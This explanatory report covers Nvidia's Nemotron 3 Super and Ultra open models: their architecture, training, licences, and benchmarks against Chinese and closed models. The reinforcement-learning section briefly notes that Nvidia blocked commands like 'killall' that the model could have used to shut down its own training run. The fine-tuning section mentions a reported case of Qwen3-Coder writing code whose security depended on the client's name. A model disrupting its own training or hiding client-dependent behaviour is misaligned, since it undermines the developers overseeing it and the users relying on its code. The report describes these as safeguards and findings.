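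The hardware site Wccftech made the boldest case. In *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Super as an Open Agentic AI Model*, Zuhair wrote that some people might think of Kimi or Qwen as the leaders in open-source AI, but that "in reality" Nemotron led. The download figures contradict this. By that month, all Nemotron models together had 45 million downloads on Hugging Face by Nvidia's own count, while Qwen had 942 million by Lambert and Brand's count. Nvidia did lead in the number of staff with Hugging Face accounts, which was nearly 4,000. Kari Briski, its vice president for generative AI software, cited that number in *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* to support describing Nvidia as the largest organisation on the site, but it doesn't measure how many outsiders use the models.

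As evidence that developers would choose Nemotron, Dignan listed companies already using the new model, including Perplexity, Palantir, Siemens, Cadence and Amdocs, and noted that all the big cloud providers would offer it. His list of launch customers did not show how much they used Nemotron or whether they would otherwise have used a Chinese model.

Dignan also argued, more generally, that most large companies will get AI through software they already buy from suppliers such as Salesforce and ServiceNow. A language model is a cost to these suppliers, so he expected them to prefer a cheap open model suited to one task over an expensive closed one. This is a plausible reason to expect demand for open models, but a supplier that cares mainly about cost has no particular reason to prefer an American one, since Qwen is also free. Such a supplier would choose Nemotron only if it were cheaper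 to run or if customers objected to Chinese models.

### Doubts at the time

The most direct objection was that Chinese models scored higher. The Decoder reported that Nemotron 3 Super was slightly ahead of gpt-oss on the Intelligence Index but behind competitors such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The Qwen model has 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, and Nemotron has 120 billion, with 12 billion active, so size does not explain the difference. The Decoder therefore made its own case for Nvidia conditional, saying the company would offer Western companies an alternative "provided" that it could produce truly competitive models.

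The Decoder observed that Western industry had not widely adopted Chinese models, which complicates the case for Nvidia as a counterweight. If most Western companies were paying for Claude or GPT, Nvidia had few users of Chinese models to win over, and its main competitors in the West were the closed American developers.

Lambert thought the gap between open models and the best closed ones was more likely to grow than to shrink. Open models had always been 6 to 18 months behind (Dignan put the gap at about six). One reason was that distillation was becoming harder. Developers could once train a model on a stronger model's complete answers, but for agents that write software, the most valuable training materials were now simulated practice environments and their prompts, which a closed company could easily hide. Another reason was that the leading companies were moving into fields such as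 law and healthcare, where much of the useful training material wasn't on the public web.

On this view, Nvidia could catch up with Alibaba and still be losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. Lambert was fairly positive about Nemotron 3 Super, and grouped it with gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax M2.5 as models with the right balance of performance and price for people to run locally. But Lambert thought the most successful open models would be small ones that do narrow, repetitive jobs for closed agents at perhaps a hundredth of the cost. That prediction complicates the case for Nvidia, because Qwen's lead in downloads was greatest among small models.

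A good free model from Nvidia could take business from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of closed models, which are among the heaviest users of its chips. Malik's headline made this the main point of the story. Thompson suggested to Huang that Nvidia was deliberately selling chips to the company that leads a field, then quickly building something similar for everyone who feels threatened by that company. This would give Nvidia more customers and make it less dependent on the leaders.

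Huang replied, "No, nothing like that." He said Nvidia has to be at the frontier of the technology but never turns its models into products, and never will, because it is not a service provider. This only partly answers the objection, because if a bank runs Nemotron on its own servers instead of paying OpenAI, OpenAI loses the sale whether or not Nvidia charges for anything.

Dignan thought the competition was good for Nvidia. In this view, open models a few months behind the frontier put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep buying chips, and Nvidia's worst outcome would be "a fat and happy OpenAI or Anthropic". If this is right, Nvidia may not want its own free models to equal the best closed ones, because that could ruin some of its best customers. Nvidia could still overtake the Chinese open models, which also trailed the closed frontier.

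Thompson asked Huang whether Nvidia could keep up well enough to win in open frontier models, given that Meta had fallen away and most of the alternatives were Chinese. "Winning that space is not important to us," Huang said. Thompson replied that somebody had to provide an open frontier model and asked who would if Nvidia didn't. Huang agreed that somebody had to make open models, and said that Nvidia was capable of it and that the work taught the company a lot about computing. He was happy for Nvidia to provide an option but did not promise that it would be the best or the most popular one.

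Meta's retreat from Llama gives some reason to worry about this. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, had told Lambert on 6 March that companies such as Google and Meta needed a reason to keep releasing models, and that it was not enough to hope they would do so out of goodwill. Ball saw open weights as insurance against government control of AI, but admitted he did not know what kind of institution would pay for them in the long run.

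In April, Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* argued that the only stable way to fund open models near the frontier is for a group of companies to share the cost. It described the Nemotron Coalition as Nvidia's attempt to start such a group with the money of "a single wealthy company". Lambert has campaigned for American open models and helped to build some, so he is not neutral. Still, the point is fair, because Nvidia can end the effort on its own as long as it pays for everything.

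### American or Western?

WIRED, Decrypt, Dignan and DeepLearning.AI wrote about an American alternative, while The Decoder wrote about an alternative for Western companies. "American" and "Western" lead to different judgements of how much Nvidia was needed.

Meta's retreat left a large gap among American suppliers, and Nvidia was the obvious company to fill it. There was more choice among Western suppliers as a whole. In the same month that Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super, the French company Mistral released Mistral Small 4, which is almost the same size at 119 billion parameters. Brand and Lambert included both in their picks for March, along with a speech-recognition model from the Canadian company Cohere.

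The difference also matters to users outside the United States. Nemotron solves the problem for an American agency that cannot use Chinese models, but a European ministry that adopts it still depends on an American company for the next version. That dependence looked riskier in early March, when the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) designated the American company Anthropic a supply chain risk. Lambert and Ball strongly disagreed with the decision, and Lambert asked why anyone in the world would let a single American company, or the American government, control their relationship with such a powerful technology. Open weights partly address this concern even when they come from America, though a ministry might still prefer Mistral.

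Some countries want a model of their own. Brand and Lambert also picked a 105-billion-parameter model from the Indian start-up Sarvam, which they said users greatly preferred to the best open models in Indian languages. Sarvam's model is not Western in the usual sense, and it competes with both Nemotron and Qwen.

Nvidia itself avoided both words when describing its models' purpose. Catanzaro told WIRED that Nvidia was an American company but worked with companies across the world, and that it was in Nvidia's interest to make the ecosystem "diverse and strong everywhere". NVIDIA (2026) called the Nemotron Coalition a "global collaboration". Its members include Sarvam, the French company Mistral and the German company Black Forest Labs, as well as American firms such as Cursor and Perplexity. Briski said the coalition's first project would be a base model developed jointly by Nvidia and Mistral,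 and that the next generation of Nemotron would build on it.

Nvidia sells chips in almost every country, so it has good commercial reasons to talk like this, and the wording is weak evidence of what it wanted. Huang's remarks about China are more revealing. He told Thompson that the United States had to win in models as well as in chips, infrastructure and applications, but he said that probably the most important strategic issue for the American technology industry was whether Chinese developers built on American technology. He argued that Chinese open models would spread to the United States, South-East Asia and Europe whatever anyone did, and that American chips and software should be ready to run them.

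The Decoder also used the word "counterweight" in relation to chips. It cited reports that DeepSeek had trained a new model entirely on Huawei hardware, which could draw other developers to Huawei. According to other reports, DeepSeek was still training on Nvidia's chips. Open models that Nvidia had optimised for its own hardware would draw developers to Nvidia instead. By this standard, Nvidia loses nothing when a developer chooses a Chinese model such as Qwen, as long as it runs on Nvidia's chips.

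## How does Nemotron 3 Super work, and what did Nvidia release with it?

In March 2026, Nemotron 3 Super's clearest strengths were its speed and openness. Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), explains how the company achieved that speed. The model has 120.6 billion parameters (WIRED reported 128 billion) and uses about 12 billion of them for each token. Nvidia trained it on 25 trillion tokens, and it can take in up to 1 million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 English words. The 550-billion-parameter model that followed in June, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has the same basic design.

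Nemotron 3 Super turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers that adjust it. *Nemotron 3 Super Throughput Notes*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka, lists 88 layers: 40 mixture-of-experts layers, 40 Mamba-2 layers, and 8 attention layers. The expert layers work on one token at a time, while the Mamba-2 and attention layers bring in information from earlier in the text.

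### Mixture of experts

Like DeepSeek's V3, Nemotron 3 Super passes each token through only a few of its sub-networks, called experts. Each expert layer has 512 experts and a router that scores them for every token. The 22 with the highest scores run, plus a shared expert that processes every token.

The experts hold 113 billion of the model's 120.6 billion parameters. Each of 40 layers has 512 experts, and each expert consists of two grids of 1,024 by 2,688 numbers, or about 5.5 million parameters. Only 22 experts run in each layer for a given token, and they account for 4.8 billion of the 12 billion active parameters. The rest are in the parts of the model that every token uses.

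Moving data often slows a mixture-of-experts model more than arithmetic does. The GPU has to fetch the selected experts' parameters from memory, and when a server spreads the experts over several GPUs, it also has to send each token's numbers to the right GPU and back. Both steps take longer when the list of numbers representing each token is longer. Nvidia's variant, LatentMoE, therefore compresses the list from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before it reaches the experts and expands it again afterwards.

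This compression makes each expert a quarter of the size, so the model can have four times as many experts, and run four times as many, with about the same computing resources. Without it, those resources would allow 128 experts per layer with five or six running, instead of 512 with 22 running. There are about 5 billion ways to choose 6 experts out of 128, and about 10^38 ways to choose 22 out of 512. Nvidia argues that more combinations improve the model's answers, although a trained model presumably uses only a tiny fraction of them. If the list is compressed below a certain width, it can no longer carry the information the experts need, and quality collapses.

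### Why Mamba-2 saves memory

An attention layer compares each new token with all the earlier ones and draws information from the most relevant. To avoid repeating work, the software stores some numbers for every token it has processed, in what engineers call the KV cache. This cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, as *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the white paper on the model family, points out. (The technical report on Super calls the growth quadratic, but that is true of the total number of comparisons, not of the memory.)

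A Mamba-2 layer keeps a block of numbers of fixed size, called the state, and updates it with each token:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

Here x_t stands for the new token's numbers and h_(t−1) for the state before the update. The layer calculates A_t and B_t from the new token. A_t sets how much of the old state to keep, and B_t sets what to add. The state takes up the same amount of memory after a million tokens as after ten.

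But a fixed-size state can't preserve everything. If a contract gives a figure on page 3 and the question comes on page 900, the state may no longer contain the exact figure, while an attention layer can still look it up. Nvidia kept eight attention layers for this reason.

Raschka calculates that these eight layers need 8 kibibytes of cache per token at 16 bits per number, or about 8 GB for a million-token text. If the 40 Mamba-2 layers were attention layers of the same kind, the total would be about 49 GB. The Mamba-2 states take up about 84 MB, based on the dimensions in the technical report. A server needs a separate cache for each conversation, so smaller caches let it handle more long conversations at once.

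The combination seems to work. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, the model scored 97% at 256,000 tokens and 92% at a million. Nvidia did most of the pretraining on stretches of only 8,192 tokens, then trained the model on another 34 billion tokens of million-token texts. This slightly lowered its maths scores, so Nvidia trained it on 17 billion more tokens, alternating long and short texts.

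### Drafting several tokens at once

A language model normally produces one token per pass through its layers. Nemotron 3 Super has two extra layers that draft several tokens ahead, a technique called multi-token prediction. The main model checks the draft in a single pass and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. Checking seven tokens together takes much less time than generating them one after another, because the GPU does not have to fetch the same parameters from memory seven times.

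The time this saves depends on how many drafted tokens the main model accepts. In Nvidia's test with drafts of seven tokens, Nemotron 3 Super accepted an average of 3.45 per check, compared with 3.33 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and 2.70 for DeepSeek-R1. On coding tasks, though, Qwen3-Next averaged 4.32 and Nemotron 3 Super 3.78. The technique helps most when a server has few users, because with many users the GPU can already serve many requests each time it fetches the parameters.

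### Pretraining in 4 bits

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers in the BF16 format. Nvidia did most of the arithmetic for Nemotron 3 Super in NVFP4, its own 4-bit format. Its four bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. These values are too coarse on their own, so every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor. If the largest weight in a block is 0.03, the scale factor might be 0.005, and the software would store the weight as 6. A weight of 0.012 would become 2.4 and be rounded to 2, which represents 0.010.

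Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, have circuits for calculating directly in this format. Some parts of the model are too sensitive for it, so Nvidia kept them at 16 bits, including the attention layers and the last 15% of the network.

The main danger in training with so few bits is that very small adjustments round down to zero, so some parameters stop learning. By the end of pretraining, the calculated adjustment was exactly zero for 7% of the model's parameters. In tests on the smaller Nano model, Nvidia found about three times as many zeros with NVFP4 as with BF16 after a trillion tokens. When it switched the Nano model back to BF16, the number of zeros returned to normal.

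Nvidia also tried switching Super itself to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens of training. The model's prediction error fell, but its benchmark scores did not improve, so Nvidia stayed with 4 bits. This is decent but inconclusive evidence that the 4-bit format did little damage. Super might have been better if trained with 16 bits from the start, but training a second copy to find out would have been very expensive.

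When Nvidia stored the state of the Mamba-2 layers in 16 bits instead of 32, the model's answers on a coding test became 37% longer without becoming more accurate. Each update to the state builds on the last, so small rounding errors accumulated. Nvidia solved this by rounding up or down at random, with the probabilities set so that the errors cancel out on average. Its Blackwell chips have an instruction for this kind of rounding.

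### Fine-tuning, with Chinese teachers

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, Nvidia fine-tuned it on more than 7 million examples of good answers and completed tasks, with an emphasis on agents that write software, search the web and use other tools.

Nvidia had to do this in two stages. The first stage gave every token equal weight, so a 30,000-token answer counted a hundred times as much as a 300-token one, and the model got worse at giving short answers to long inputs. In the second stage, Nvidia therefore gave every conversation equal weight, whatever its length.

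Other models generated many of the training examples, and most of those models were Chinese. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 supplied new answers for maths, programming and science. Qwen3-Coder and MiniMax M2.5 generated examples of how to operate programming tools, and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 helped to produce 1.5 million examples of tool use. Nvidia also used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b heavily. Chinese models also contributed to pretraining. According to NVIDIA's (2026) model card, a small Qwen3 model translated 390 billion tokens of web pages.

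This complicates the idea of Nemotron as an alternative to Chinese AI. Nvidia trained the model's parameters from scratch rather than modifying Qwen, and a user who adopts it no longer depends on Alibaba for the next version. But Nvidia relied on Chinese companies continuing to publish strong models. If Beijing restricted such releases, Nvidia would have to rely more on gpt-oss and its own models, or pay human experts.

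Nemotron 3 Super could also inherit its teachers' faults. Nvidia found that some teacher models occasionally wrote answers that promoted "nationalistic narratives" or aligned with particular political entities, and it removed these by searching for keywords and text patterns. Nvidia doesn't name those models in the model card. A keyword search can find slogans, but it would probably miss a problem like the one Hirundo reported in Qwen3-Coder, where the security of the code depended on the client's name.

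### Reinforcement learning

In the next phase, Nvidia trained the model on its own attempts using GRPO, a method DeepSeek introduced. For each task, the model writes 16 answers and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers to a maths problem are correct and each correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer is 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. If all 16 are correct, none beats the average and the model learns nothing, so Nvidia left out problems the model already solved reliably.

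Nvidia trained the model on 21 kinds of task at once, from maths and puzzles to resisting efforts to bypass its safety training. Training on one kind alone sharply reduced performance on others. Nvidia says the model made more than 1.2 million attempts at the tasks during training.

Nvidia trained the model on software engineering in a separate stage because each attempt takes so long. The model received a real bug report and a copy of the code, worked on a fix, and earned a reward only if the repaired program passed its tests. Many of these attempts ran on machines that also hosted the training software, so Nvidia blocked commands such as "killall" that the model could have used to shut down its own training run.

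The last stage trained the model on human preferences, such as which of two answers people like better. People can't judge millions of answers, so Nvidia built a second model, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, to predict their judgements.

### What it takes to run the model

At 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes, so the weights need about 241 GB. An H100, the Nvidia data-centre GPU that preceded Blackwell, has 80 GB of memory, so three would fall just short of holding the weights, let alone the cache. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its guide, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B BF16*, gives instructions for four H100s. Nvidia's model card gives eight as the minimum.

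At 4 bits per parameter, the weights need about 60 GB. Scale factors add half a bit per parameter, bringing the total to 68 GB, and some layers stay at 8 or 16 bits. A user in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-NVFP4 on single DGX Spark* puts the actual size at 75 GB. That fits on a single RTX Pro 6000, a workstation graphics card, or on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. After training the model, Nvidia made this compressed version in less than two hours on eight GPUs, and found that it kept 99.8% of the original's accuracy on the median benchmark.

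All the experts have to be in memory because the router may select different ones for the next token, but the computation is roughly that of a 12-billion-parameter model. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so Nemotron 3 Super needs about 24 billion operations per token, compared with 241 billion for a model of the same size that used every parameter. A ministry could keep the whole model on one desktop machine, but it would run slowly. The forum user measured 23 tokens a second, so a long task of 64,000 tokens would take about 45 minutes. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) measured up to 484 tokens a second from commercial services, which would finish the same task in just over two minutes.

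### How much faster is it?

Nvidia's main claim was that Nemotron 3 Super generates up to 2.2 times as many tokens per second per GPU as gpt-oss-120b, and up to 7.5 times as many as Qwen3.5-122B. Nvidia tested all three models on its own B200 chips, with 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output. It ran each model with two programs, vLLM and its own TensorRT-LLM, and reported the faster result.

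Nemotron and gpt-oss had 4-bit weights, while Qwen ran at 16 bits, so each Qwen parameter took up about four times as much memory. A chart in the launch-day version of the report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), also shows Nemotron at 16 bits. In that format it was only about twice as fast as Qwen, as Raschka points out, and slower than gpt-oss.

Artificial Analysis, which had access to the model before its release, ran its own test on eight B200s. The test used 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, which is closer to summarising a long document than to writing a large program. Artificial Analysis ran every model in vLLM with multi-token prediction turned off.

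| Test | Input and output (tokens) | Nemotron format | Compared with gpt-oss-120b (4-bit) | Compared with Qwen3.5-122B (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8,000 and 64,000 | 4-bit | 2.2 times | 7.5 times |
| Nvidia | 8,000 and 64,000 | 16-bit | 0.6 times | about 2 times |
| Artificial Analysis | 50,000 and 2,000 | 4-bit | 1.11 times | about 1.7 times |

Nemotron's speed advantage over gpt-oss is therefore large when the model generates a lot of text and small when it mostly processes input. Most of its 7.5-fold speed advantage over Qwen in Nvidia's test comes from the number format, so a company that ran a 4-bit version of Qwen would see a smaller difference. With that version, the difference might disappear in the Artificial Analysis test, where Qwen was only 40% slower despite its 16-bit weights.

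Throughput also doesn't measure how many tokens a model needs to finish a job. Artificial Analysis found that Nemotron 3 Super used about 40% more output tokens than gpt-oss-120b on its benchmarks. If that ratio held for a company's own work, Nemotron would take about a quarter longer to finish a job even with 11% higher throughput. With 2.2 times the throughput, it would finish about 1.6 times as fast.

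These tests show that Nemotron 3 Super is fast on the latest Nvidia chips. None of them involved another manufacturer's chips, and the model card lists only Nvidia hardware as supported. The older H100 lacks circuits for NVFP4, so anyone using one would have to choose the 8-bit or 16-bit version.

### What Nvidia published

Nvidia released much more than the finished weights:

- The finished model in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, and the base model as it was before fine-tuning, which suits developers who want to do their own.
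- The Qwen-based model that predicts human preferences.
- Most of the pretraining data. The main collections contain about 11 trillion tokens, of which 9.1 trillion come from an English web collection that includes translated and machine-written text.
- Large parts of the fine-tuning data, and most of the practice environments for reinforcement learning.
- The training recipe, with the code, and the software for repeating Nvidia's evaluations.

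Nvidia did not release all of the data. The model card lists private datasets from other companies, including programming problems from HackerRank and a collection of professional translations. Nvidia also withheld several of its own datasets, including some it used to train the model on long texts and software engineering. Some of the published data is available only to applicants Nvidia approves.

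Nemotron 3 Super falls just short of being a fully open model. Artificial Analysis gave it 83 on its Openness Index, behind only models from Ai2, the developer of Olmo, and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. It also found Nemotron 3 Super far more capable than any other model that was as open.

Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat the training, even with all of the data. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 1.8 × 10^24 operations for this model. A thousand chips, each sustaining a quadrillion operations a second, would need three weeks. That is feasible for a large company or a national computing centre, but not for a university department.

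The data is useful even to people who don't fully retrain the model. A researcher can search it to see whether a benchmark's questions were in the training material, or how much of that material a Chinese model wrote. Developers can also reuse it. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of Nemotron 3 Super for Welsh and British users. The model's developers mixed 15,000 chats from a Nemotron dataset with Welsh legislation and parliamentary proceedings, presumably to keep the model from losing its general skills, a common side effect of fine-tuning.

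DeepSeek and Alibaba published much less than Nvidia about how they made their models. Neither released the training data for R1 or Qwen3, so outsiders can't check what the models were trained on. Their technical reports have still been valuable, including to Nvidia, which took both GRPO and its method of balancing the load between experts from DeepSeek.

### The licence

The Chinese companies have the advantage on licences. R1 and Qwen3 use the MIT and Apache licences, which corporate lawyers have known for decades, whereas Nvidia wrote its own licence for Nemotron 3 Super. Reddit user __JockY__ wrote in *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license* that the original terms contained "rug-pull clauses" and restrictions on modifying the model. Nvidia then replaced them with the more permissive Nemotron Open Model License.

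Nvidia's licence is perpetual, free and irrevocable (NVIDIA, 2025). It allows commercial use and modification, and Nvidia claims no rights over the model's output. Anyone who passes the model on has to include the licence and keep the copyright notices. These terms are close to those of the Apache licence, but two other terms could cause problems for some users.

A user who sues anyone claiming that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright loses the entire licence. For example, a newspaper that used Nemotron and then sued Nvidia for training on its articles would have to stop using the model. The equivalent clause in the Apache licence applies only to patent suits and withdraws only patent rights.

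Users also agree to follow US export controls and sanctions, and any dispute goes to a court in California. Many foreign companies accept such terms for American software, but a government that wants open weights to avoid depending on another country's decisions might object to them. The MIT and Apache licences contain no similar terms.

Nvidia has since said it will use a shared licence, OpenMDW, for future Nemotron releases. The Linux Foundation (2026), which oversees many open-source projects, released version 1.1 of the licence on 28 May 2026. It covers a model's weights, code, data and documentation together. Arcee AI, an American developer that made the same change, explains in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW 1.1* that people can modify and distil its models and use them commercially, for any purpose.

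It is unclear which licence now applies to Nemotron 3 Super. NVIDIA's open-source page lists OpenMDW 1.1 for the whole Nemotron 3 family, while the model's catalogue entry, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16*, lists the Nemotron Open Model License. A cautious user would check the licence file that came with the download.

A model released under OpenMDW can still come with other licence terms. Nvidia published another model, Nemotron Parse 2.0, under OpenMDW but put its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, under a separate licence, so users had two sets of terms to follow. Fontana (2026) criticised the release that August in *For Approval*, on a mailing list where open-source specialists review new licences.

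## How do Nvidia's models compare with the best Chinese ones?

Nvidia's models run faster than the leading Chinese open models but do worse on most tests of quality. The quality gap was wide in March 2026 and narrowed in June, when Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra. By December it had widened again, and Amazon had overtaken Nvidia as the developer of the best American open model.

Most of the scores below come from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The company replaces the index's tests as they become too easy for models, so a score means little without its version number. The scores from January to June 2026 use version 4.0. Version 5 came out in October.

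### March 2026: models of the same size

Artificial Analysis gave Nemotron 3 Super 36 points at its release, three more than gpt-oss-120b and six fewer than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. The three models are about the same size, so this is the fairest comparison of how well their developers trained them. Nemotron's three-point lead over gpt-oss-120b is a modest achievement because OpenAI had released that model seven months earlier.

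Nvidia's own results are similar. The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super*, describes the model as at least as accurate as both Qwen and gpt-oss-120b. But on the 25 tests for which it gives scores for both Nemotron and Qwen, Nemotron won 7 and lost 18. Four of the wins were by less than half a point, while eleven of the losses were by more than five points. Nemotron did much better against gpt-oss-120b, with 18 wins and 9 losses.

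| Test | Task | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, with tools | Competition mathematics | 94.7 | 89.6 | no score |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 81.2 | 78.9 | 88.0 |
| GPQA, no tools | Graduate-level science questions | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench, with OpenHands | Fixing real bugs in software | 60.5 | 66.4 | 41.9 |
| Terminal Bench Core 2.0 | Working from a command line | 31.0 | 37.5 | 18.7 |
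| TauBench, retail | Simulated customer service | 62.8 | 62.6 | 67.8 |
| TauBench, airline | Simulated customer service | 56.3 | 66.0 | 49.2 |
| TauBench, telecom | Simulated customer service | 64.4 | 95.0 | 66.0 |

Nemotron's clearest wins over Qwen were in competition mathematics and short programming problems. It mostly lost on agent tasks, even though Nvidia had emphasised agents in its training. On SWE-Bench, Nvidia tried three programs for turning a model into a coding agent, and Qwen led by six to eight points with each, so the choice of program doesn't explain the result. The widest gap was on the telecom test, in which the model has to solve a simulated customer's problem using a telecom company's software tools. This is close to the work Nvidia was advertising Nemotron for.

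### March 2026: models of any size

The best of the larger Chinese models was Z.ai's GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters. According to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, it scored 50 on the index, three points above Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and three below Claude Opus 4.6, the best closed model when GLM-5 came out. Nemotron 3 Super was therefore 14 points behind the best Chinese model and at least 17 behind the best closed one.

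A model six times as large ought to be better, so the gap does not reflect badly on Nvidia's training methods. But it matters to a company that wants an open model for difficult work and has the hardware to run a big one. GDPval-AA, one of the tests in the index, rates models on office tasks such as preparing presentations and analysis, using the same kind of Elo scale as Arena. Nemotron 3 Super scored 1027 and Kimi K2.5 scored 1309, so Kimi's work should beat Nemotron's about 84% of the time.

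### June 2026: Nemotron 3 Ultra

On 4 June, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, the 550-billion-parameter model it had finished pretraining by March. In Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026), the 4-bit version that Nvidia recommends scored 47.7, compared with 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the time. Nvidia had narrowed the gap from 14 points to 6 in less than three months. Ultra was also the best American open model, 8.5 points ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B. The 16-bit version scored 48.2, so compression lowered the score by only half a point.

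The table combines scores from March to June. The scale had not changed by June, since Super still scored 36 that month and Doubleword, a company that hosts Ultra, lists Ultra's score under version 4.0.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Available by | Score (version 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic (closed) | not public | June | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (closed) | not public | April | 60 |
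| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI, China | 1 trillion | April | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic (closed) | not public | March | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 1.6 trillion | April | 52 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, China | 744 billion | March | 50 |
| **Nemotron 3 Ultra** | Nvidia, US | 550 billion | June | 48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, China | 1 trillion | March | 47 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Alibaba, China | 122 billion | March | 42 |
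| Gemma 4 31B | Google, US | 31 billion | June | 39 |
| **Nemotron 3 Super** | Nvidia, US | 120 billion | March | 36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | 120 billion | March | 33 |

Ultra scored two points below GLM-5, which had come out before Nemotron 3 Super, so Nvidia was still at least three months behind the Chinese leaders. Size explains less of this gap than it did in March. Ultra has fewer total parameters than GLM-5, but it uses more of them for each token (55 billion, compared with 40 billion) and so does more computation.

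Closed models had also improved. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models six points behind GPT-5.5 at the end of April. By June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61 points, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*. Kimi K2.6 was seven points behind it and Ultra was 13 behind.

Ultra's results were uneven. Its GDPval-AA rating rose to 1378, better than Kimi K2.5's. Kimi K2.6 was rated 1520 in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026), so its work should beat Ultra's about 69% of the time. On coding, Ultra was about a point behind Gemma 4 31B, which is less than a tenth of its size. On a set of research-level physics problems, Ultra scored 3%, no better than Super. When Ultra didn't know something, it usually declined to answer rather than guess, which is useful to businesses because a confident wrong answer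 can be expensive.

### July to December: the Chinese models pull ahead

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 six weeks after Nvidia's Ultra. K3 is five times as large and scored within three points of Claude Fable 5, the leading closed model, in tests by Artificial Analysis (2026). Lambert wrote in Interconnects that no open model had been so close to the frontier since DeepSeek-R1. He attributed R1's position to DeepSeek's unusual speed in adopting a new technique, whereas Moonshot had scaled up well-known methods.

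Franzen (2026) explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot unveiled on 23 October, is K3 with further training after pretraining. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The model scored 55 on version 4.3.2 of the index and ranked fourth among all models, open or closed, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

In late October, the two best open models available for download were DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which followed V4, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Alibaba, whose models dominate the download counts, was not among the leaders in either April or October, although it had previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, Qwen 3.8, in July. Nvidia's closest Chinese competitor was therefore Qwen at 120 billion parameters and Moonshot among the largest models.

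Version 5 of the index widened the gap between the best closed model and the best open one from 3 points to 12, although the models themselves had not changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced this version four days after the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 60% of its weight on tests whose questions or answers are secret. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 46, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 each scored 32.

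Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 12 on version 5 of Artificial Analysis' tests, according to its *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*. The median for large open models is 24, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46. In early December, Artificial Analysis gave a score of 11 to MiniCPM5, a Chinese model with only 15 billion parameters.

The 34-point gap is not directly comparable with the 6-point gap in June. Version 5 has several tests on which Ultra gets almost nothing:

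- On Terminal-Bench-Science, which sets scientific research tasks, it scored 0%.
- On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of coding and command-line tasks, it scored 0.5%, though it had managed 54% on version 2.1 of the same benchmark.
- On FrontierCode 2.0, it scored 1.1%.

These three tests make up 40% of the index. A measure of how often a model avoids giving false answers makes up only 5% of the index but accounts for about a third of Ultra's 12 points. Ultra also can't process images, which Artificial Analysis includes in some of the tests for models that can.

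FrontierCode is probably the most informative of the three for a software company. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) describes 132 tasks from real open-source projects. The score depends on whether the project's maintainers would accept the model's change, and a single serious fault means no credit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5%. Chinese developers had made real progress on this kind of work since the spring, while Ultra, six months old by December, had not changed.

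The gap between Nvidia's models and the best Chinese ones has widened since June. No single version of the index covers the whole period, but Ultra was already behind Kimi K2.6, and Moonshot has since released two better models. It is harder to tell whether the gap is also wider than in March.

### Nemotron 3.5 and Nemotron 4

Nvidia announced its next general model, Nemotron 4 Super, on 1 December and plans to release it in early 2027. In the announcement's summary, Nvidia claimed that the model "delivers" the highest efficiency in its class and generates tokens five times faster with "frontier accuracy". Nobody outside Nvidia and its partners can test these claims until the release. Nemotron 4 Super will be the first of its family, so any larger Nemotron 4 model will come later.

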